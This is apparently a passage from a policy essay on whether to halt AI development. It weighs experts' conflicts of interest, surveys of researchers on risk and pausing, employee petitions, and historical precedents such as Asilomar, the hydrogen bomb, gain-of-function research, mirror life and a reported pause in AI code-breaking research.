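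A second experiment, with 261 people and four houses in Pittsburgh, avoided that flaw. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a reason to be accurate suggested about $204,000, while those with a hidden conflict suggested about $236,000 and those who had to write out their conflict by hand suggested about $255,000. Estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

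Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that some of these advisers exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say, while others feel freer to mislead once they have given a warning. Listeners can also feel awkward about rejecting advice if that implies the adviser is corrupt. In another experiment, advisers gained if people chose the worse of two dice rolls for prizes. Of those who received the bad advice, 52% followed it when the adviser kept quiet about the conflict, and 81% followed it when the adviser disclosed the conflict, even though they trusted the advice less. People were far less likely to follow the advice when someone else told them about the conflict privately.

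Other experiments have found that disclosure works. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. This criticism comes from one of the researchers who found that disclosure can have harmful effects, but it fits the auditors and the students with the lawsuit, who were biased without knowing it.

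The dice result probably applies little to newspaper readers, who can ignore an executive's opinion without embarrassment. It might apply to a senator meeting that executive in person, or to an outside evaluator working in the company's offices. The failure to discount enough is a more general problem, because even people who know that Dario Amodei runs an AI company don't know how many percentage points to subtract from his estimates.

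Loewenstein and colleagues found that people did better when they heard a conflicted adviser and an unconflicted one together, each labeled, as long as the biased advice was obviously biased. This is hard to arrange for AI, because almost everyone who knows the subject well has some stake in it, including the people who warn about it.

### The interests of people who warn

Safety organisations depend on donors who think AI is dangerous. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, according to Transformer, which says Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder. A safety group that decided the danger was small would struggle to justify its existence to its donors. Its staff would also disagree with many of their friends, since people in the field often live, work and socialise together. Transformer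 quotes a group of researchers who worry that this leads to groupthink, and that concerned scientists read too much into signs of "rogue" behaviour in AI models.

These interests are real, but they involve much less money. OpenAI's employees made about 30 times as much from that one share sale in 2025 as Coefficient Giving had given the whole field. An engineer at a safety nonprofit could often earn several times as much at an AI company, which is a financial incentive to be less alarmed about AI, even if friendships and reputation encourage alarm.

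The two sides' finances also overlap. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, also invested. A halt would presumably hurt those investments, so the institute's campaign for one goes against Tallinn's financial interest, although it helps the institute's reputation as a campaigner.

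Another charge is that warnings help the leading companies, because strict safety rules cost a large company relatively little and can keep small rivals out of the market. Karpf makes this charge against Amodei, whose proposals he thinks all benefit Anthropic. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a similar alliance of interests behind American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The laws suited both Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who faced less competition that day. The bootleggers' profits did not make the Baptists insincere or wrong about alcohol.

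Whether it is fair to accuse a speaker of self-interest depends on what the speaker proposes. The accusation is strongest when a company asks the government to require what that company already does. It hardly applies to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would forbid every leading company from training its next model. Under a freeze at today's level, the company with the best model would keep its lead and save the cost of research, but would lose the growth that supports its share price. Opponents of restraint have interests too. Jensen Huang, who opposed Amodei's plan, runs the company that sells most of the chips used to train AI models.

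### How much to discount

How much to discount an expert's testimony depends on how predictable the answer was. Suppose a typical AI researcher would say "continue" 95% of the time if continuing is safe and 80% of the time if it is dangerous, and would otherwise say "stop". Someone who initially considers the two possibilities equally likely should respond as follows.

| What the researcher says | Chance of hearing it if continuing is safe | Chance of hearing it if continuing is dangerous | Belief afterwards |
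|---|---|---|---|
| "Continue" | 95% | 80% | 54% that it is safe |
| "Stop" | 5% | 20% | 80% that it is dangerous |
| "Stop", when stopping would also help the speaker's firm | 15% | 20% | 57% that it is dangerous |

In the first row, the belief is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80). As in the earlier example, approval barely changes it. "Stop" has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of danger, but it is much weaker evidence if the speaker might have said it for commercial reasons. The last row assumes that the firm's interest produces extra warnings only when continuing is safe. If it also raised the chance of a warning when continuing is dangerous from 20% to 30%, the belief in danger would be 67%.

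With the same numbers, about 5 of 100 researchers who answered independently would say "stop" if continuing were safe, and about 20 if it were dangerous. A poll result of 88 to 12 in favour of continuing would therefore be evidence of danger, and would raise the belief in it from 50% to 82%. But nobody knows the true probabilities, and researchers who share an employer, a literature and a set of friends do not answer independently. Still, the example shows why a large majority for continuing is, on its own, weak evidence about whether continuing is safe.

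The same reasoning applies to campaigners. If someone who works for a group that wants a halt has a 99% chance of saying "stop" when continuing is dangerous and a 95% chance when it is safe, hearing them say it should raise a listener's belief in danger from 50% to only 51%. If the same person said the danger had been exaggerated, the listener's belief in safety should rise from 50% to 83%.

Testimony against interest is persuasive because the speaker would be worse off if people acted on it. American courts apply this idea when they admit some second-hand statements they would otherwise exclude, on the theory that people seldom say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them.

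Speaking in favour of a halt may cost an executive much less than it seems to. Suppose a halt would cost the executive $1 billion, and a speech supporting it raises its chances by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected cost of the speech is $1 million, and a reputation for responsibility could easily be worth more than that. A promise to stop if every rival stops costs even less when the rivals are unlikely to agree. Even action can cost little, as when Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its training delay.

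A speaker's sincerity is harder to doubt when they accept a loss in advance in order to speak freely. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left the company that year, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI later said it would not take back such shares. His refusal is good evidence that he believed what he said about the danger, though he could still have been mistaken. He now heads the AI Futures Project, whose influence depends partly on people taking that danger seriously, so his more recent warnings should be treated with more scepticism than his first.

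## What AI researchers say about halting their own field

In surveys, many AI researchers see a real chance of disaster, and more oppose developing AI as fast as possible than support it. But when a scientific society asked researchers directly about a halt, most opposed it. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a public warning in 2026 without asking for a halt.

### A direct question about stopping

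The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society in the field, surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 people who responded, two-thirds gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. About a fifth were students.

RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) paraphrases one survey question as whether researchers should halt work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) until they could fully control it. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* describes the condition for resuming work as having safety mechanisms in place, and reports that 70% of respondents opposed a pause.

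People could oppose this halt for different reasons. According to RTInsights, some of the majority thought nobody could enforce it, and they may well agree that AGI is dangerous. Full control is also a demanding condition for ending a halt, so a researcher who would welcome a two-year moratorium might still reject a halt that could last forever.

Other respondents probably saw little danger for a halt to prevent. About 76% thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. To someone who believes that, a halt would give up useful research to avoid a remote danger. The respondents answered before AI research accelerated in 2026, and some might answer differently now.

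Most respondents did not want a race either. The Decoder reports that 82% wanted public control of any AGI that private companies developed. About 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, as O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) note in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

Far fewer than 475 people may have answered the question behind the 70% figure, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots. Most of the percentages in AAAI's chapter on ethics and safety are exact multiples of 1/160, which suggests that about 160 people answered those questions. If a similar number answered the questions on AGI, the 70% has a margin of error of about seven points, which would still leave a clear majority. Self-selection is a bigger worry, and AAAI warns about it in the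 chapter on robots.

### How likely researchers think a disaster is

The best-known estimates of the danger come from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that they asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question. In one version with a median of 5%, the mean was 16.2%, because some people gave much higher numbers.

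About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, though most wanted more research on reducing the risks.

Researchers who put the risk at 5% could still oppose a halt if they expect that, during it, rivals would continue or alignment research would stall. The earlier formula assumes that a halt removes the danger. On that assumption, going ahead at 5% is reasonable only if a disaster would be less than 19 times as bad as a needless halt, and most people would consider extinction far worse than that.

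Critics think the survey makes researchers look more alarmed than they are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links it to the effective altruism movement's interest in AI as an existential threat, an interest that critics say distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities, because it treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. The sample may also be skewed, because about 85% of the people invited did not take part, and those who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it.

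Katja Grace, who led the survey, answers the statistical objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents received about $50, which gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to reply. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few left in protest at the questions about extinction.

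Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate was also 5%, and worry about extinction is unlikely to have drawn them to the survey. Some of the bias may run the other way, because people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than others to respond, and those who did gave higher estimates of the risk.

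Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and roughly 1,400 of them, or 7%, gave a figure of 5% or more. The survey cannot show what the researchers who didn't reply think, but it makes it very unlikely that only activists are alarmed.

The 5% is only a rough guide. Respondents to the same survey gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but that they could do every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so these answers are hard to reconcile. Grace accepts that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable. She also admits that the survey does not show how much of the 5% is literal extinction and how much is some other permanent disaster.

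Experts disagree just as widely about predictions that can eventually be checked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

Survey results can depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event that adapted one of Grace's questions about extinction. The audience's median answer before the event was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. The audience had chosen to attend, the question differed slightly, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys.

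More recent studies found that experts are very concerned but agree little on a remedy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed, but only five if practical safeguards were adopted. This suggests that the experts expect a lot from measures short of a halt, although "dangerous capabilities" was one of the remaining five. The study counted a loss of over $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is a much lower bar than extinction.

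Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees disagreed about when it might happen and how to govern it. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier companies. Company researchers who said only what suited their employers would probably not have described the danger this way, though the same forecast also makes the companies' products sound very powerful.

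### Speed and other worries

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran a larger survey in June and July 2024. They wrote to 99,516 people who had recently published papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Their sample was broader than Grace's because it included people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study it. About 77% of the sample worked in universities or research organisations.

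Four in ten respondents disagreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible" and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). This counts against the idea that the whole profession wants to go faster, but it doesn't show support for a halt, because anyone who wants careful testing before a release could also disagree with the statement.

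O'Donovan and colleagues also asked people, in an open question, what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. The researchers present this as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in AI safety.

The 3% figure for existential risk is compatible with Grace's median, because someone who puts extinction at 5% but thinks a flood of misinformation is nearly certain could easily name misinformation. Some related worries were also counted in other categories, including alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1%). Together with existential risk, these make up at most 12% of answers, since one answer could count in several categories. About 1.6% of answers mentioned the speed of development, and 1% mentioned a fear that progress would slow down.

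About half of respondents thought AGI was inevitable. They were more likely than other respondents to want development to go as fast as possible, but also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%). So convincing researchers that AI will become extremely powerful will not necessarily turn them against building it.

The two survey teams have criticised each other's methods. AI Impacts points out that O'Donovan and colleagues got a response rate of about 4%, compared with its own 15%, and left out a fifth of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues give their rate as 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people they analysed were 4.3% of those invited. O'Donovan's team accepts that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply.

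### Researchers compared with the public

The public sees fewer benefits in AI than researchers do and is more willing to stop it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 US adults (SiliconANGLE, 2025). About 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. For "expert-level AI", 40% wanted a halt until it was proven safe and controllable, and another 17% wanted it never to exist (Future of Life Institute, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*).

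The institute was campaigning for a ban at the time and released its statement on superintelligence the same week. The condition in the poll closely matches the one in the statement. It is easy to agree to wait until something is safe if the question leaves out the downsides of waiting and whether other countries would wait too.

Even so, the public supported a halt much more than the researchers AAAI surveyed did. Both surveys offered a halt that would last until people could control the technology. About 64% of the public chose that or a permanent ban, while 70% of the researchers rejected it. One survey asked about research and the other about development, but that small difference probably does not explain the whole gap. The researchers may know something the public does not, or they may oppose a halt because of how they chose their careers or what they stand to gain. These two surveys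 cannot show how much each of these explains the gap.

Other comparisons show the same difference in outlook.

| View | AI researchers | Public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% (UK) | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% (UK) | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| AI brings both high risks and high benefits | 41% | 21% | Bao and colleagues, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues |
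| AI should develop as quickly as possible | 29% | 5% (US) | Tech Brew; Future of Life Institute |

The last row exaggerates the gap. The researchers agreed or disagreed with a single statement about AI in general, and many people will agree with a statement that sounds positive. The American poll covered only expert-level and superhuman AI, which are more frightening.

Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, and the largest group saw both high risks and high benefits. Only 21% were plainly positive. Someone who sees both could support a halt or a faster schedule, depending on how they weigh the two.

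The two groups are closer on regulation. The Pew Research Center compared 1,013 AI experts with the American public in 2025. The experts were more optimistic about AI, but both groups wanted more regulation, as O'Donovan and colleagues note. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), a fuller report on O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, found that researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream". Roughly, they wanted people to have a say in how others use AI, and much less in upstream decisions about what researchers build, and a halt would be one of those decisions.

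### What 1,386 employees asked for

The surveys by AAAI and O'Donovan's team mostly reached university researchers, but companies build the frontier models. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of those companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They said that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" of capabilities accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. They argued that society might need more time, but that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone.

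The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, including technical tools and methods of governance. They did not ask anyone to use the tools yet. They proposed no speed limit, no date and no level of danger at which a slowdown should begin, and they did not commit their own employers to anything. A signatory might therefore want a halt next year or hope that one is never needed.

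The signatories include many of the people who lead AI companies or their research. Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and several other co-founders of Anthropic signed. So did Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; and the chief scientist of Meta AI.

Their support makes the statement politically important but weakens it as evidence that the signers were speaking against their own interests. An Anthropic engineer who signed was publicly agreeing with the head of the company. The request would also require little of the companies, at least until a government used the tools. Still, if conflicts of interest simply determined what these people said, we would expect them to reassure the public, and they warned that their own work might get out of control.

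The signatories' personal comments differed widely. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly so everyone would know that others saw a possible need for coordination. He wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, thought that the plan would work only if it was international and that a bad version could make things worse.

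### Whether staff can speak freely

Some employees say much more than is in the joint statement. Coxon resigned from an AI company in September 2026. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, publicly affirmed Coxon's concern and put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. His estimate is at least twice the median in Grace's survey and covers a much shorter period than most of her respondents considered. A selection effect probably explains part of the difference.

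Coxon and Hubinger shared a concern, but Coxon left and Hubinger was still leading alignment work at a frontier company. An outsider who counted only resignations would have missed Hubinger's view, and one who took staying as a sign of confidence would have thought Hubinger held the opposite view.

Hubinger could say this publicly while working for Anthropic, but employees who tell outsiders about problems inside a company may take a bigger risk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

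The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

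Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break a real rule while telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know, and a company can have good reasons to keep some information from all outsiders. Nobody can judge which rule the three broke, or whether OpenAI enforces it evenly, without seeing the evidence.

Employees who believe that talking to evaluators can get them fired will say less, even if OpenAI had good reasons for firing the three. Public statements by current staff may therefore understate what they know. Staff can say some things publicly, since many OpenAI employees had signed the July statement, some with alarming comments. But they signed alongside their own research leaders and disclosed nothing confidential. The dismissals matter more for detailed evidence about particular models, which outsiders need most and have the most trouble getting elsewhere.

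### What a signature can show

A petition doesn't show what share of a profession agrees with it. The 1,386 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* would represent 46% of the employees who considered signing if there were 3,000 of them, and 10% if there were 14,000. Almost three times as many people signed it as answered AAAI's survey, but the survey also counted the people who said no. Petitions that list names do have an advantage, because readers can check who signed, what those people know and what they have to lose.

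People also sign texts they only partly agree with. For *Why They're Worried*, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, interviewed 37 signatories of the 2023 open letter and found a wide range of motives. Many did not expect a six-month pause to happen. Relatively few were mainly worried about human extinction, and competition between the companies was a more common concern. Many saw the letter as a way to draw attention to the problem, so its thousands of signatures are poor evidence of how many experts wanted the pause it described.

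The same caution applies to a statement that the Center for AI Safety organised on 18 November 2026, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

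Some of the signatories were safety researchers and others were accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. Both groups could agree that Anthropic's conduct contradicts its warnings, but the safety researchers would want the company to stop racing, while the accelerationists might want it to stop warning. Many of the signatories do not work for AI companies, so they risked less by signing than an Anthropic employee would have. Their agreement is evidence about Anthropic's reputation, but weak evidence of how many experts want a halt.

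A survey could find that out if it described a specific proposal. AAAI's question didn't specify who would have to stop, and a researcher might reject a halt in one country but accept a two-year halt in both the United States and China that inspectors could check. Asking opponents whether they doubt the danger, the enforcement or the value of the extra time would also help. Finke suggests surveying AI experts in both countries about the risks and the most promising ways to address them, and expects contradictory answers with no clear majority.

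## Other fields that faced the question

Surveys record what AI researchers think about a halt, but they cannot show how well researchers judge their own field. Scientists in other fields have also had to judge whether to halt their research, and in some cases enough time has passed to see how those judgements turned out.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Some worried they might create a new disease by accident. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee on the hazards and called for an international meeting.

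The signatories led the field, and Berg had already postponed an experiment of his own. Most signatories were professors with little money at stake, but that soon changed for two of them, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer. About three months after the letter appeared, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method, which the two had invented. In 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies.

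About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They decided to resume most of the work under safety precautions matched to the estimated risk, and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. Accounts of the meeting often attribute some of this caution to a group of lawyers, who told the scientists that anyone hurt by an experiment could sue. Evidently, self-interest can also push researchers towards caution. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had been making public policy in private.

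The public had a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a special laboratory for the riskier experiments. In July 1976 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on them, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and decided to set up a review board. George Wald, a Harvard biologist and Nobel laureate, opposed the research, Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually*. Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel-winning biologist, defended it in a letter to the mayor, which a magazine published as one of *The Nobel Letters* (Lederberg, 1976).

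Some people wanted the board to combine supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens. The city manager, James Sullivan, rejected this because he thought it would create hostile camps, as he told the council (Sullivan, 1976). He chose residents who lived near the laboratories but had no stake in the research. According to Cambridge Day, they included a physician, a clerk, a scholar of urban development and a nun who worked as a nurse, and none had done biological research. They listened to both sides as a jury would.

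The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. In January 1977 it unanimously found that the work could go ahead under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's (The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*). The most dangerous experiments would remain forbidden, and a new five-member committee would oversee the rest (The Harvard Crimson's *City Council Approves DNA Research*). The council enacted almost all of these terms in February, seven months into a moratorium that was meant to last three. Even Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had fought the research and had just tried to extend the moratorium by 90 days, voted for them.

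Cambridge Day reports that the scientists who favoured the research had the more polished argument and that the existing data supported them. The polish is a little worrying, because lay people can recognise a confident manner more easily than a sound argument. But the board added rules the scientists had not asked for, so it did not simply accept what they told it.

The board's verdict has held up well. Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to recombinant DNA, and the method soon produced human insulin for people with diabetes. In the late 1970s biologists tested one of the main fears by putting a virus's DNA into bacteria in a high-security laboratory. They found that the DNA in this form was far less infectious than the virus itself. By December 1977 the NIH was already considering relaxing its rules, at a meeting that *Recombinant DNA* (Carlson and Goldhaber, 1977) described as overflowing.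 The danger seems to have been smaller than Berg and his colleagues feared, but they could not have known that in 1974, and the delay they asked for turned out to be short.

### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, American officials had to decide whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which could be a thousand times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. They asked for advice from the General Advisory Committee of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which Oppenheimer chaired. Most of its members had worked on the first atomic bombs.

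The General Advisory Committee met in Washington on 29 and 30 October 1949. Eight of its nine members attended, while Glenn Seaborg was away in Europe. All eight advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. Six of them wrote that the "extreme dangers to mankind" wholly outweighed any military advantage, as quoted in Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. They hoped the United States could set an example of restraint. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the bomb an evil thing "considered in any light".

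These scientists opposed a project that many physicists would have found fascinating and that would have brought their field money and prestige. But they did not oppose their field as a whole. The same report recommended making more atomic bombs, and Milestone Documents points out that work on the Super would have taken resources from that effort. Nobody yet knew how to build a Super, so the committee was partly defending a programme that already worked.

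The committee was also less united than it looked. Seaborg had written to Oppenheimer beforehand that he regretted the prospect of a huge effort on the weapon but could not conclude that the country should refrain. At the 1954 hearing where Oppenheimer spoke of "technically sweet" ideas, a lawyer pressed him on whether the committee had been unanimous. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* also records that he denied his opposition had been permanent, then shortly afterward agreed that he had signed a statement that a super bomb "should never be produced".

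The Atomic Energy Commission was divided over whether to develop the hydrogen bomb and told President Truman that it could not finally settle the question, as a memorandum in the US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* shows. Other physicists, especially Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, lobbied for the bomb, as did military leaders and members of Congress. In January 1950 Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build it. They said yes, and he ordered the work to go ahead.

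The committee had foreseen this argument and replied that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that the United States could retaliate with atomic bombs. The United States tested its first true hydrogen bomb in 1952 and the Soviet Union in 1955. Herbert York, a physicist who had run a laboratory that designed hydrogen bombs, later concluded that the committee had been basically right. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he argued that the United States could have waited to see what the Soviet Union did and still caught up in time, protected meanwhile by its large stock of atomic bombs.

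York's view is more credible because he was criticising the decision that had made his career. But he was judging whether restraint would have been safe, which is a lower standard than whether it would have worked. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If both men were right, a pause would have carried little risk for the United States but would not have prevented the arms race.

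### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

Some virologists alter viruses in ways that could make them spread more easily or cause worse disease, hoping to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. In 2014, after several safety lapses at American government laboratories, two groups of scientists published opposing statements within weeks of each other. The Cambridge Working Group called for an objective assessment of the risks and benefits of experiments that could create a new pandemic pathogen, and for curtailing those experiments until the assessment was complete. Scientists for Science replied that researchers could do such work safely and that existing rules were adequate.

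Both groups included eminent scientists. Scientists for Science included virologists who did this kind of work, whereas many leading members of the Cambridge Working Group were epidemiologists and others whose own research would continue under a halt. The effect of a halt on a scientist's laboratory was therefore a fairly good, though imperfect, predictor of their position. The epidemiologists also had relevant knowledge, since they study how an escaped virus would spread.

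In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments of this kind on influenza and two coronaviruses, and asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The NIH later let some of the affected projects continue. The government also commissioned a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages, but there was very little data on how often people make mistakes in high-security laboratories. The chance of a rare disaster cannot be measured directly, which makes it one of Weinberg's trans-scientific questions.

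In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and replaced it with a special review of the riskiest proposals. Only a handful of projects went through that review in the next few years, which critics took as a sign that the definition was too narrow. In 2024 the Biden administration announced a broader policy that was to start in May 2025.

President Trump ordered a replacement for the policy just before it took effect. His order of 5 May 2025 ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and paused it at home until officials had written a new policy. They had 120 days and missed the deadline. The United States was now in a second pause, more than a decade after the first, and scientists still disagreed about which experiments either one should cover.

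The research has not clearly prevented a pandemic or clearly caused one, so the debate over it remains largely unsettled. The origin of Covid-19 is still in dispute. If investigators traced it to a laboratory, that would greatly strengthen the case for caution, but it would not show how much useful knowledge the paused experiments would have produced.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things on Earth use almost exclusively one form of each. Biologists have made some mirror-image molecules, which are useful because the body breaks them down slowly. But a complete mirror bacterium could be dangerous, because immune systems might fail to recognise it and the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to digest it.

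In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror organism could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants on an enormous scale. They asked scientists not to build one, and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had given up her own work towards a mirror cell. The group also included the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter.

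This is probably the clearest example of researchers turning against their own project. Adamala had chosen the work because she believed in it, and she changed her mind after talking to experts on immunity and biosecurity. The original team lacked that expertise, since a specialist in building cells had no particular reason to know how an immune system would respond to one.

Most of the authors gave up little. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, nobody was selling one, and they wanted research on mirror-image molecules to continue. At conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed which research to restrict. Ting Zhu, a leading maker of mirror-image enzymes in China, argued in *Nature* that year against restricting research on mirror-image molecules, his own field.

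No government had a treaty to offer, and in January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* complained that the international community still lacked a plan. The restraint therefore depends on scientists and funders continuing to agree. It has not been seriously tested, because nobody is close to being able to break it.

### The request to stop AI code-breaking

The most recent case concerns AI itself, though the danger is narrow. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps online data private, and cryptographers test it by trying to break it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described two new attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model. One seriously weakened a proposed signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, but neither affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026),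 thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to gain this skill, because engineers were choosing new algorithms to replace the old ones.

The next findings were more serious. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their unreleased models had separately led them to weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but they now planned to replace their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule.

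The statement does not mention a pause. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources, says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all stopped AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency. Anthropic had reportedly been waiting since October and Google since November. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports a request to pause but says it is unclear whether every company complied. On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

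The agency was also considering permanent rules that might require security clearances for sensitive work, limit what customers could do with AI models and give the agency the first look at important discoveries. The NSA has its own interest, because a weakness that only it knows about is useful for spying. But it also has to protect American systems, and these two jobs can conflict.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, argued against slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should be careful about when and how they disclose a dangerous result, but objects to slowing the discoveries themselves. She argues that people trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can count on a mathematical discovery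 staying inside one country or a few companies. She discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

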